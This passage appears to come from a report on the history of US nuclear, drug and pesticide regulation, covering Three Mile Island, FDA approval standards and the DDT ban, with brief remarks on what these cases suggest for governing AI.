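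In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Its chairman told Congress that the agency no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, though it supported wider use of the method (Hendrie, 1979). That is a sensible way to treat such estimates, because they are more useful for finding a plant's weaknesses than for deciding whether nuclear power is acceptable.

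### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The control panel was confusing, and operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. About 144,000 people left their homes. Careful studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

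One accident is not enough to refute Rasmussen's figure, but it would be surprising if the figure were right. American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975, and at a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt even in 500 reactor-years is only 2.5%. Lewis and colleagues had warned that the true rate might be much higher.

The NRC should have been more embarrassed by how much of this it could have known. Rasmussen's study had already identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, while the agency's rules still concentrated on breaks in large pipes. Lewis and colleagues had complained about this six months before the accident. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. Collingridge's dilemma is about acting before the evidence exists, but in this case much of the evidence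 existed and the NRC had not used it.

The NRC stopped granting operating licences for almost a year. It toughened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and set up an office to study data from working plants. It also required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a reactor.

The evacuation rule unintentionally gave states a veto over finished plants, because evacuation plans needed the cooperation of state and local officials. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed not to run it. Massachusetts tried the same with Seabrook, just over the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to assume that officials would help in a real emergency, and Seabrook got its licence in 1990. One can see the states' refusals as local democracy working or as a few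 politicians blocking plants that others had approved.

### Waste and the very long run

Spent reactor fuel remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so its disposal is the clearest test of long-run regulation in this history. Scientists had agreed by 1957 that deep salt deposits were the best place for it. In 1970 the AEC announced a repository in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without first studying the geology and groundwater thoroughly. The state geologist objected and turned out to be right, and the AEC abandoned the plan in 1972.

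Congress tried a more orderly approach in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The Department of Energy would find a site for a deep repository, the NRC would license it, and nuclear utilities would pay a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they generated. In return, the government promised to start taking their spent fuel by January 31, 1998. In 1987 Congress cut the search short and named a single candidate, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants and little influence in Congress.

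The 1998 deadline passed without a repository. Utilities had to keep storing the fuel themselves, so they sued for breach of contract and have since received more than $10 billion from taxpayers. Congress overrode Nevada's veto in 2002 and the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project two years later and Congress stopped funding it.

Even the period that a safety standard should cover was disputed. The Environmental Protection Agency chose 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court rejected this because the National Academy of Sciences had advised covering the time of greatest risk, which could come much later. The agency then extended the standard to a million years. Nobody can check a forecast that long, so the standard in practice governs which computer models and assumptions a regulator will accept.

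In 2026 the United States still has no permanent repository for commercial spent fuel. About 90,000 tonnes of it is stored mostly at working and closed power plants. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Texas's challenge to the licence for a private storage site in the state, but that site would also be temporary.

This long delay has so far caused little physical harm, because steel and concrete casks store the fuel safely for decades. It has lasted because the casks let each government leave the problem to the next with little political damage, whereas choosing a site provokes immediate opposition. But such delay isn't inevitable in a democracy. Finland gave the host municipality a veto, won its consent and built a deep repository.

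### Did regulation price nuclear power out?

The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts cost $39 million for 175 megawatts. Its owners applied for a permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960, and they met no protest. The Seabrook plant cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts and took from 1973 to 1990. Per unit of capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for inflation.

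The industry has long blamed regulators for increases like this. In a 1994 report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, consultants accused the NRC of "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". The NRC's chairman at the time conceded that some of its requirements might have cost more than their safety benefits justified. AIER (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, blames both "activist regulation" and subsidies that encouraged utilities to build too many designs and scale them up too quickly.

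Three cost studies help sort out these explanations. In *A Reactor-Level Analysis of Busbar Costs for US Nuclear Plants, 1970–2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors as it left the plant, including construction, financing, fuel and operation. The most expensive reactors produced power at roughly four times the cost of the cheapest. Since the same federal regulator oversaw all of them, regulation alone is unlikely to explain such a wide spread, although plants finished later faced stricter rules.

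Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, compared the overnight costs, which exclude interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries. For American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs almost tripled, to around $2,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. For those finished after the accident, costs ranged from about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt. The accident and the rules that followed probably raised costs further, but they cannot have started the increase.

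The same comparison found that costs rose much more slowly in France, where a single state-owned utility built large batches of similar reactors, and that they fell in South Korea, which did the same with a few imported designs. Both countries regulated reactor safety, so having a regulator does not make rising costs inevitable. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs leave out the expense of delay, which is a large part of what went wrong in America, and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. South Korea discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and it had to shut several reactors while it replaced the parts. Some of the country's savings may therefore have come from less safety checking.

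*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down American construction costs by component and activity. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers' productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. These findings do not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management, because rules that require more paperwork and inspection also create work for supervisors.

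The early prices were also misleadingly low. General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in 1963 for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it in order to create a market. General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Some of the later increase in prices therefore occurred because buyers started to pay the real cost.

Slower growth in electricity demand also reduced reactor orders. American electricity use had been doubling about every decade, and utilities ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity use grew much more slowly, just as high interest rates made long projects expensive. The last orders of that era came in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident.

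Regulation probably did the most damage when it changed during construction. The AEC's two-step system let companies start building before the main safety questions were settled, and settling them later could mean tearing out finished work. On this reading, leniency in the 1960s caused part of the expense of the 1970s and 1980s. The NRC later offered a single combined licence to avoid the problem, but that alone did not prevent delays and overruns. The first reactors completed under it, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget.

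### Regulators told to go faster

American policy has recently turned back towards promoting nuclear power. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities in both parties. The act cut licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which requires decisions on new reactors within 18 months. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

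The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final on October 22, 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies applying for a commercial licence may now use test data and analyses from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tried out. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The agency proposed the rule in April, received 136 comments and finalized it in less than seven months, which is quick for a federal regulation. The change looks fairly modest.

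A second rule, announced in November, narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning the AEC tried to keep quiet in 1956. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety questions. Its chairman supports the change. But someone must now decide in advance which questions are significant, and could misjudge them, as experts did before Three Mile Island.

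The NRC has proposed much larger changes. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reports on a 553-page plan from July that may be the most consequential reform of reactor licensing in a generation. In September the agency proposed dropping requirements it considers outdated and allowing more risk-based flexibility for both existing and new plants.

*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues of attempts to reform the NRC since 1979, finds that the current reforms are making the agency more efficient, but warns that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence. The AEC's history supports the warning, since its haste to protect the industry from controversy over emergency cooling harmed the industry more than the original test results had. It will be hard to tell for years whether the new rules reduce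 safety, because serious accidents are so rare that even a doubling of the risk might go unnoticed.

### International control

National regulators had no power over other countries' nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from the nuclear case, cites the view that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

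Later agreements required less of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects their facilities to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. It is now a popular model in proposals for governing AI. Like the AEC, it both promotes and polices nuclear technology, but it does not license reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and negotiate towards disarmament.

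The treaty has worked better than many people expected, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all have nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and then tested one. According to one explanation Hatz reports, agreement became possible because by the 1960s the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. If that is right, the treaty depended on a balance of power that did not exist in 1946.

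### What one country's reactors can show

The American record shows that democracies can regulate a danger before it has killed people. The Atomic Energy Commission had licensing procedures and radiation limits in force by 1957, when commercial nuclear power had barely begun. It also required containment buildings to guard against accidents that had never occurred, and the one at Three Mile Island worked during the 1979 accident.

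The overall quality of the regulation is much harder to judge. About 100 reactors with one major accident are too few to distinguish careful rules from good luck. The safety record also leaves out the harm from rejecting reactors that should have been approved. Utilities that cancelled reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident, but no one can say exactly how many of those reactors would have been built under a better regulator.

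The success also depended partly on the technology. Reactors are large, few and immobile, so an inspector can work at each one, but inspectors cannot be present everywhere an open-weight AI model runs.

The clearest lessons concern how the regulator was organised. Congress took 20 years to separate promoting nuclear power from regulating its safety, and the NRC began systematically studying reports from the plants it regulated only after an accident. Both problems could have been fixed without predicting the future. Medicines provide better evidence on wrongful approvals and refusals, because researchers can often compare what happened in countries that made different decisions about the same drug.

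## The history of medicines regulation

For most of American history, anyone could sell a medicine without asking the government, and officials could object only afterwards. In 1938 Congress gave them the power to object before a new medicine went on sale. It has argued ever since about how much proof to demand and how long sick people should wait for it.

### From labels to premarket approval

The first general national food and drug law took 26 years to pass. A government chemist proposed one in 1880, and members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills before the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded products. In 1911, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not about what the medicine could cure. Congress extended the law to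 false claims of cures the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, was acquitted under that test, although a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die.

In 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then a small part of the Department of Agriculture, and a few outside lawyers drafted a bill to replace the existing law. One of those lawyers, Cavers, explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* why Congress took five years to pass it. Medicine makers fought the FDA's power to seize a suspect product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue, and the Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising. The drafters did not propose requiring companies to get permission before selling a medicine, and Cavers thought nothing so ambitious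 could have passed.

In the autumn of 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee started selling sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, as a raspberry-flavoured liquid. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety. It killed 105 people, 34 of them children (The Scientist, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a few animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but no law required either.

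The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find what was left, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. Less than six gallons had killed 105 people, so at the same rate the rest could have killed about 4,000 more. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol. Selling the same product as a "solution" would have broken no law.

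Senator Royal Copeland, who had sponsored the stalled bill, now introduced a short one that barred the sale of any new drug until the government had found it safe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and Congress included a similar rule in the main Act that President Roosevelt signed in June. Companies had to send the FDA evidence of safety, but they could start selling the drug after 60 days if the agency did nothing.

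### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he was mainly interested in high prices and extravagant advertising. His bill was in trouble by 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad had been giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. It had damaged the limbs of more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Researchers discovered the harm only after many people had used the drug (Hooper and Henderson, 2024).

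In the United States, the 1938 rule worked. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, considered the safety evidence more anecdotal than clinical and kept asking for better data, which prevented the 60-day review period from expiring. But the American company had already given thalidomide samples to 1,200 doctors, supposedly for research. The FDA later attributed similar deformities in 17 American births to the drug.

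Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a medicine worked, using well-controlled studies on people who had given informed consent. They also had to report serious side effects and wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug. The FDA had to check whether the drugs it had approved on safety alone since 1938 worked. By 1984 it had reviewed more than 3,400 products and found about 1,050 of them ineffective.

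### Does tragedy make law?

For both laws, a bill was already before Congress when the disaster happened, and its supporters knew how to use the disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes it as a commonplace among scholars that a disaster angers the public and politicians respond with a statute. Both laws seem to fit that account, but it leaves out the existing bills and their supporters.

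There is little evidence of public anger in 1938. Cavers found only one front-page mention of the bill in the New York Times in five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power*, gives much of the credit for the Act to the FDA and its allies. A former FDA employee, summarising Carpenter's account in Asterisk, writes that newspapers paid little attention to the sulfanilamide deaths, which were mostly of black men, until an official report described the death of a young white girl. In 1962, when Kefauver's bill was failing, his subcommittee leaked the story of Frances Kelsey to the Washington Post.

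The disasters mainly affected what the laws contained. Cavers believed that Congress would have passed some food and drug law anyway, but none of the earlier bills required premarket approval of new drugs. Kefauver lost his price controls but got a requirement that companies prove their drugs work. That requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative and which existing law had already kept off the American market. After a disaster, legislators in a hurry seem to pass whatever proposal is ready, which may not closely fit the disaster.

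### Harm that takes a generation to appear

The requirement to prove effectiveness did help against another kind of harm. From the 1940s American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago reported that it had worked no better than a placebo in a trial of more than 1,600 women. The law did not yet require proof that a drug worked, and doctors went on prescribing DES to pregnant women for another 18 years.

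In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. That November the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. By then several million Americans had taken it or been exposed to it in the womb. About one in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, usually in their teens or twenties, and many more had trouble having children.

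An ordinary trial could not have found this. If a company had given DES to 1,000 pregnant women and followed their roughly 500 daughters for decades, it would have had only a 39% chance of seeing even one case of the cancer. As a rule of thumb, if none of n patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a trial of 3,000 people with no cases cannot rule out a risk of nearly one in 1,000. Most trials also end within months or a few years, and many exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses.

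Herbst's group found the link because the cancer was so rare in young women that eight cases stood out. If DES had caused the same number of extra cases of a common disease, doctors might never have noticed. But a regulator that required proof of benefit in 1953 could have kept DES from pregnant women without knowing about the cancer. Requiring proof that a product works therefore gives people some protection even from harms nobody has foreseen.

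### Drug lag and the cost of refusing

Critics of the 1962 law worried that it was keeping new medicines from patients. Companies introduced 233 entirely new drugs in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. The cost of developing a new drug rose from about $1.2 million to $11.5 million within a decade.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the new law for the whole decline in new drugs. As Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, he modelled the number of new medicines as a function of demand, using data from 1948 to 1962. He then predicted how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to regulation. He concluded that the law had hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

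This method counts the effects of other changes at the time as effects of the law. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, and thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that fewer adventurous drugs would have entered testing even if the FDA's whole staff had "gone fishing".

The number of ineffective drugs the law kept out is also disputed. Peltzman's sources suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective even before 1962, whereas the FDA's review rejected about 30% of the older products it examined. The figures are not directly comparable because the review also covered combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman's count excluded.

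Estimates based on American figures alone were unstable. The economist Martin Baily estimated that the 1962 law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data to his equation, the estimate rose to almost 10.

They therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies faced the same science and the same fear of another thalidomide, but did not need formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs discovered per unit of research spending fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American law about doubled the research cost of a new drug, and that other causes raised it at least as much. The effect of regulation could be larger, since Britain also tightened its safety rules in 1963 and British companies wanted to sell in America.

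A related complaint was "drug lag", the delay before a medicine available in one country reaches another. The pharmacologist William Wardell popularised the term in the early 1970s by listing medicines that British patients could get and Americans could not. He argued that one of them, the heart drug practolol, might save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was an early beta-blocker, and other beta-blockers were later shown to save lives after heart attacks. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. American caution delayed access to valuable beta-blockers, but it also protected Americans from practolol's side effects.

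Not all of a drug lag comes from the regulator, because a company may apply later in one country than in another. Parker (1984), in *Regulation Lag*, notes that marketing dates alone cannot separate the company's delay from the regulator's. Researchers also need to know when each company applied.

### Patients demand faster approval

Patients influenced the FDA more than economists did. In the 1980s, people dying of AIDS had little reason to fear a drug's long-term side effects, and in October 1988 more than 1,000 activists protested at the agency's headquarters. According to Asterisk, Carpenter thinks this attack on the agency's moral reputation was far more powerful than criticism of drug lag. He also thinks the FDA kept more control over the resulting reforms than many histories suggest.

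In 1987 the FDA widened access to experimental drugs for seriously ill patients with no alternative. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company win approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that researchers expect to predict a benefit to patients. For an AIDS drug, this might be a patient's count of immune cells, which changes long before researchers can compare survival rates. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

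Under accelerated approval, a company has less reason to hurry its confirmatory trial once its drug is on sale. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection for preventing premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 while its makers contested the withdrawal. In Gans's model of learning by use, a planner can stop using a technology as soon as bad news arrives, but the FDA took about three and a half years to withdraw Makena, even though it had the legal power to do so. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the agency require confirmatory trials to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

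Congress dealt with ordinary delays in 1992 by charging companies for reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to rule on standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). Congress later cut the standard deadline to ten months. The fees paid for more reviewers, and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

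Critics said that the fees made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulated. The auditors found no large change in the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, which was 3.1% for drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% for those approved in the eight years after. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the years of life lost to drugs that were later withdrawn at 56,000, as an extreme upper limit.

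Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker looked instead at when in the review period the FDA approved each drug. They reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to later be withdrawn for safety reasons. The FDA disputed their analysis. Difficult applications may also take longer to review, so the deadline may not have caused the problems. Even if Carpenter's team was right, user fees could still have saved lives overall, because more reviewers can work faster without taking more risks. A fixed deadline, however, may tempt them to stop asking questions.

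The former FDA employee in Asterisk thinks the bargain worked. The agency's headcount more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and in recent years it has reviewed new drugs faster than any other regulator. He concedes that critics still object to how much the agency relies on industry fees.

### Vioxx, and watching drugs already on sale

The FDA was much slower to act on dangers that emerged after approval. In 1999 it approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach. A trial the next year found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug as among those on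 a placebo.

David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is far more people than DES gave cancer, but the harm was harder to notice because heart attacks are not unusual in older patients with arthritis. Public confidence in the FDA suffered too. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

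Before 2007 the FDA could withdraw a drug or negotiate with its maker, but had few options in between. That year Congress let the agency order new safety studies and label changes, and require special precautions for risky drugs. Congress also told it to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for signs of harm, so that it would not have to rely on reports from doctors. The Congressional Record shows that these changes were in the same bill as the renewal of the user fees that drug companies pay the FDA. The fees come up for renewal every five years, which gives Congress a regular opportunity to amend drug law without waiting for a disaster.

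Injured patients can also sue, and their lawsuits sometimes uncover documents that regulators have never seen. Kessler and Vladeck (2008) argued that FDA approval should not stop patients from suing over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court took that view of brand-name drugs in 2009. In 2013 it rejected the claim of a woman badly injured by a generic drug, although former FDA commissioners had told the Court in that case that the agency was not equipped to guarantee public health on its own.

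### How much proof is enough?

A drug trial, like any regulator, can err by passing an ineffective drug, which statisticians call a Type I error, or by rejecting an effective one, a Type II error. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and an ineffective drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. Companies typically make trials large enough that an effective drug has at least an 80% chance of passing.

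Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these numbers came from other industries, especially manufacturing, and take no account of how sick the patients are. They propose choosing the standard that does the least expected harm. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

pαA + (1 − p)βR

where p is the chance that the drug does not work, α and β are the chances of a false approval and a false refusal, and A and R are the harms that each error does to patients. For a trial of a given size, reducing α increases β.

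Suppose that half of all drugs tested work and that each trial is just large enough to meet the usual standard of a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work (α) and a 20% chance of refusing one that does (β). That standard is the best choice only if a false approval is almost five times as harmful as a false refusal. If the two errors are equally harmful, the regulator should accept an 8% chance of each. If a false refusal is five times as harmful as a false approval, the regulator should accept a 20% chance of approving a useless drug to cut the chance of refusing a good one to about 2%.

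Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best approval standard for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases, using data on the burden that each imposes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment, the best standard gave a useless drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, the chance was 1.2% to 1.5%. By this calculation, the usual standard of 2.5% was too cautious for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

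These figures depend on how one weighs side effects against a lost chance of treatment, and patients may disagree with regulators about that. The standard also affects which drugs companies choose to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) treats it as a bet that companies can take or decline, and recommends a threshold of roughly C/4R, where C is the cost of a trial and R is now the company's profit if the drug passes. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug would earn $1 billion. With a 25% threshold, a company could expect $250 million from testing a drug it knew to be useless. The formula gives a threshold of 1.25%. A regulator that relaxed its standard for deadly diseases might therefore attract many more bad drugs, and the assumption that half of the drugs tested work would no longer hold.

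The idea of weighing the two errors against each other is over 60 years old, but *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) notes that drug developers had not used it until recently. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence and could let companies run smaller trials for some diseases. This may not be a radical change. A comment on a statistics blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), complained that the first approach in the draft still calibrates a trial to its Type I error rate.

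Other recent changes put more weight on speed. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers promising some companies whose products served national health priorities a decision within one or two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve. Asterisk reports that the agency had by then lost an estimated 15% of its staff, and that its political leaders were overruling the staff who remained. In 1992 Congress had sped up reviews by funding more reviewers. With fewer staff, the agency will probably have to check less or make other applicants wait if it is to go faster.

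### What a medicines regulator can learn from

The United States has repeatedly corrected its drug laws, though often after many people had died. It could do so partly because a medicine is a well-defined product. A pill made today has the same ingredients as the one in last year's trial, so evidence about one applies to the other. An "FDA for AI" would have difficulty relying on test results in this way, since developers can change a model after testing it and customers can put it to uses nobody tested.

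Randomised trials helped just as much. Chance decides who gets the drug, so a difference between the groups can show that the drug caused a benefit or a harm even when doctors and manufacturers believe otherwise, as many did about DES. The FDA made companies use such trials, though it did not invent them. It also had its own scientists, who could recognise a weak application, and Kelsey was able to stop thalidomide under existing law. As a permanent agency, it could keep records and have a bill ready when Congress was willing to listen.

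Regulators are still poor at noticing the people they harm when they refuse or delay approval of a drug, and those people rarely know that the decision affected them. Regulators are also slow to detect rare or delayed side effects, and may take years to notice that a drug is making a common disease more frequent. Trials are least useful when a medicine harms people who never took it. An antibiotic, for example, can cure the patients in a trial while helping resistant bacteria spread to people outside it.

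## Pesticides and farm antibiotics

A farmer who sprays a field or medicates a herd sees the benefit within weeks, but the harm can take decades to build up, and much of it falls on people who never bought the product. Neither DDT nor farm antibiotics caused a disaster like the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937, so governments had to decide when the evidence was strong enough to act.

### DDT and the burden of proof

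Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but nobody knew it killed insects until 1939. During the Second World War, the United States used it against the lice that carry typhus and the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Farmers and households took it up after 1945 because it was cheap and kept working long after they sprayed it. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) puts American use over the next three decades at about 1.35 billion pounds.

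The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 required companies to register a pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. The Act was mainly meant to ensure that labels were honest and products worked. If the department refused a registration, the company could demand one "under protest" and sell the product anyway, and the government then had to prove in court that the product broke the law. Congress ended registration under protest in 1964.

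Scientists had been warning about DDT since the mid-1940s. It dissolves in fat but barely in water, so animals store it and pass it on to their predators. In response, the Forest Service stopped spraying DDT near water in 1957, and the Department of Agriculture began phasing it out of its own pest control programmes a year later. Farmers could still use it, and national use peaked in 1959 at about 80 million pounds.

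Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) made pesticides a public issue. Between 1963 and 1969, four government committees recommended phasing out DDT. The Department of Agriculture, like the Atomic Energy Commission, was regulating a product that it also wanted people to use. It cancelled some uses of DDT from 1967, but not the largest, which was on cotton.

In December 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over pesticide regulation. Weeks later, after a lawsuit by the Environmental Defense Fund, a court ordered the EPA to start cancelling DDT's remaining registrations. The EPA did so but let sales continue during the cancellation process. The Fund went back to court over this, and the agency reconsidered but again decided to let sales continue (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974).

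The hearing on the cancellations lasted seven months and produced 9,312 pages of testimony. The examiner recommended keeping every use that the Department of Agriculture considered essential. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, overruled him in June 1972 and banned nearly all remaining uses on crops, effective at the end of that year.

In his opinion for the EPA (1972), Ruckelshaus relied most heavily on the harm to wildlife. Birds that ate DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, laid eggs with thin shells. Researchers had also compared wild eggs with older ones in museums and found that shells had thinned since DDT came into use. The evidence on human health was much weaker. Mice on high doses developed tumours, but studies of exposed workers had found no harm. Ruckelshaus thought these studies were too short to detect cancer. Researchers could also hardly find an unexposed group for comparison,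 because so many people had been exposed to DDT. He called the possibility that DDT caused cancer in people "remote and unquantifiable".

Ruckelshaus could still ban DDT because of how he divided the burden of proof. The EPA had to present evidence of risk and, where its case depended on safer substitutes, show that they existed. Manufacturers and farmers then had to rebut that evidence or show that the benefits were worth the risk. Doubt, which had favoured pesticides in 1947, counted against them by 1972. But Ruckelshaus did not treat uncertainty alone as decisive, and he accepted that the risks might have been tolerable if farmers had had no alternative.

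The United States banned DDT in 1972, 27 years after it went on general sale. American use had already fallen by about 85% since 1959, partly because insects had become resistant and better products had appeared. According to EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975), the amount of DDT in the American diet fell by 86% between 1970 and 1973. Most of that period came before the ban took effect, so the ban cannot explain all of the decline.

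The ban on DDT did not cover exports or public health uses. Critics sometimes blame it for deaths from malaria, and it may have made some foreign donors more reluctant to pay for spraying. A 2001 international treaty restricts DDT but still allows countries to use it against insects that carry disease, and in 2006 the World Health Organization endorsed spraying it inside houses. It is sensible to treat disease control differently from farming, since treating the walls of a house takes far less DDT than spraying a cotton field and may save the lives of the people inside.

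Many farmers switched to organophosphates, which break down faster than DDT but are more poisonous to the people who apply them. The EPA and the Department of Agriculture had to set up a training programme to prevent accidents. One organophosphate, chlorpyrifos, later became the subject of an even longer dispute.

### A ban on any risk of cancer

In 1958 Congress tried to eliminate one slow-developing harm, cancer caused by food additives. The Delaney clause, named after Representative James Delaney, barred any additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. It did not allow regulators to weigh the risk against any benefit.

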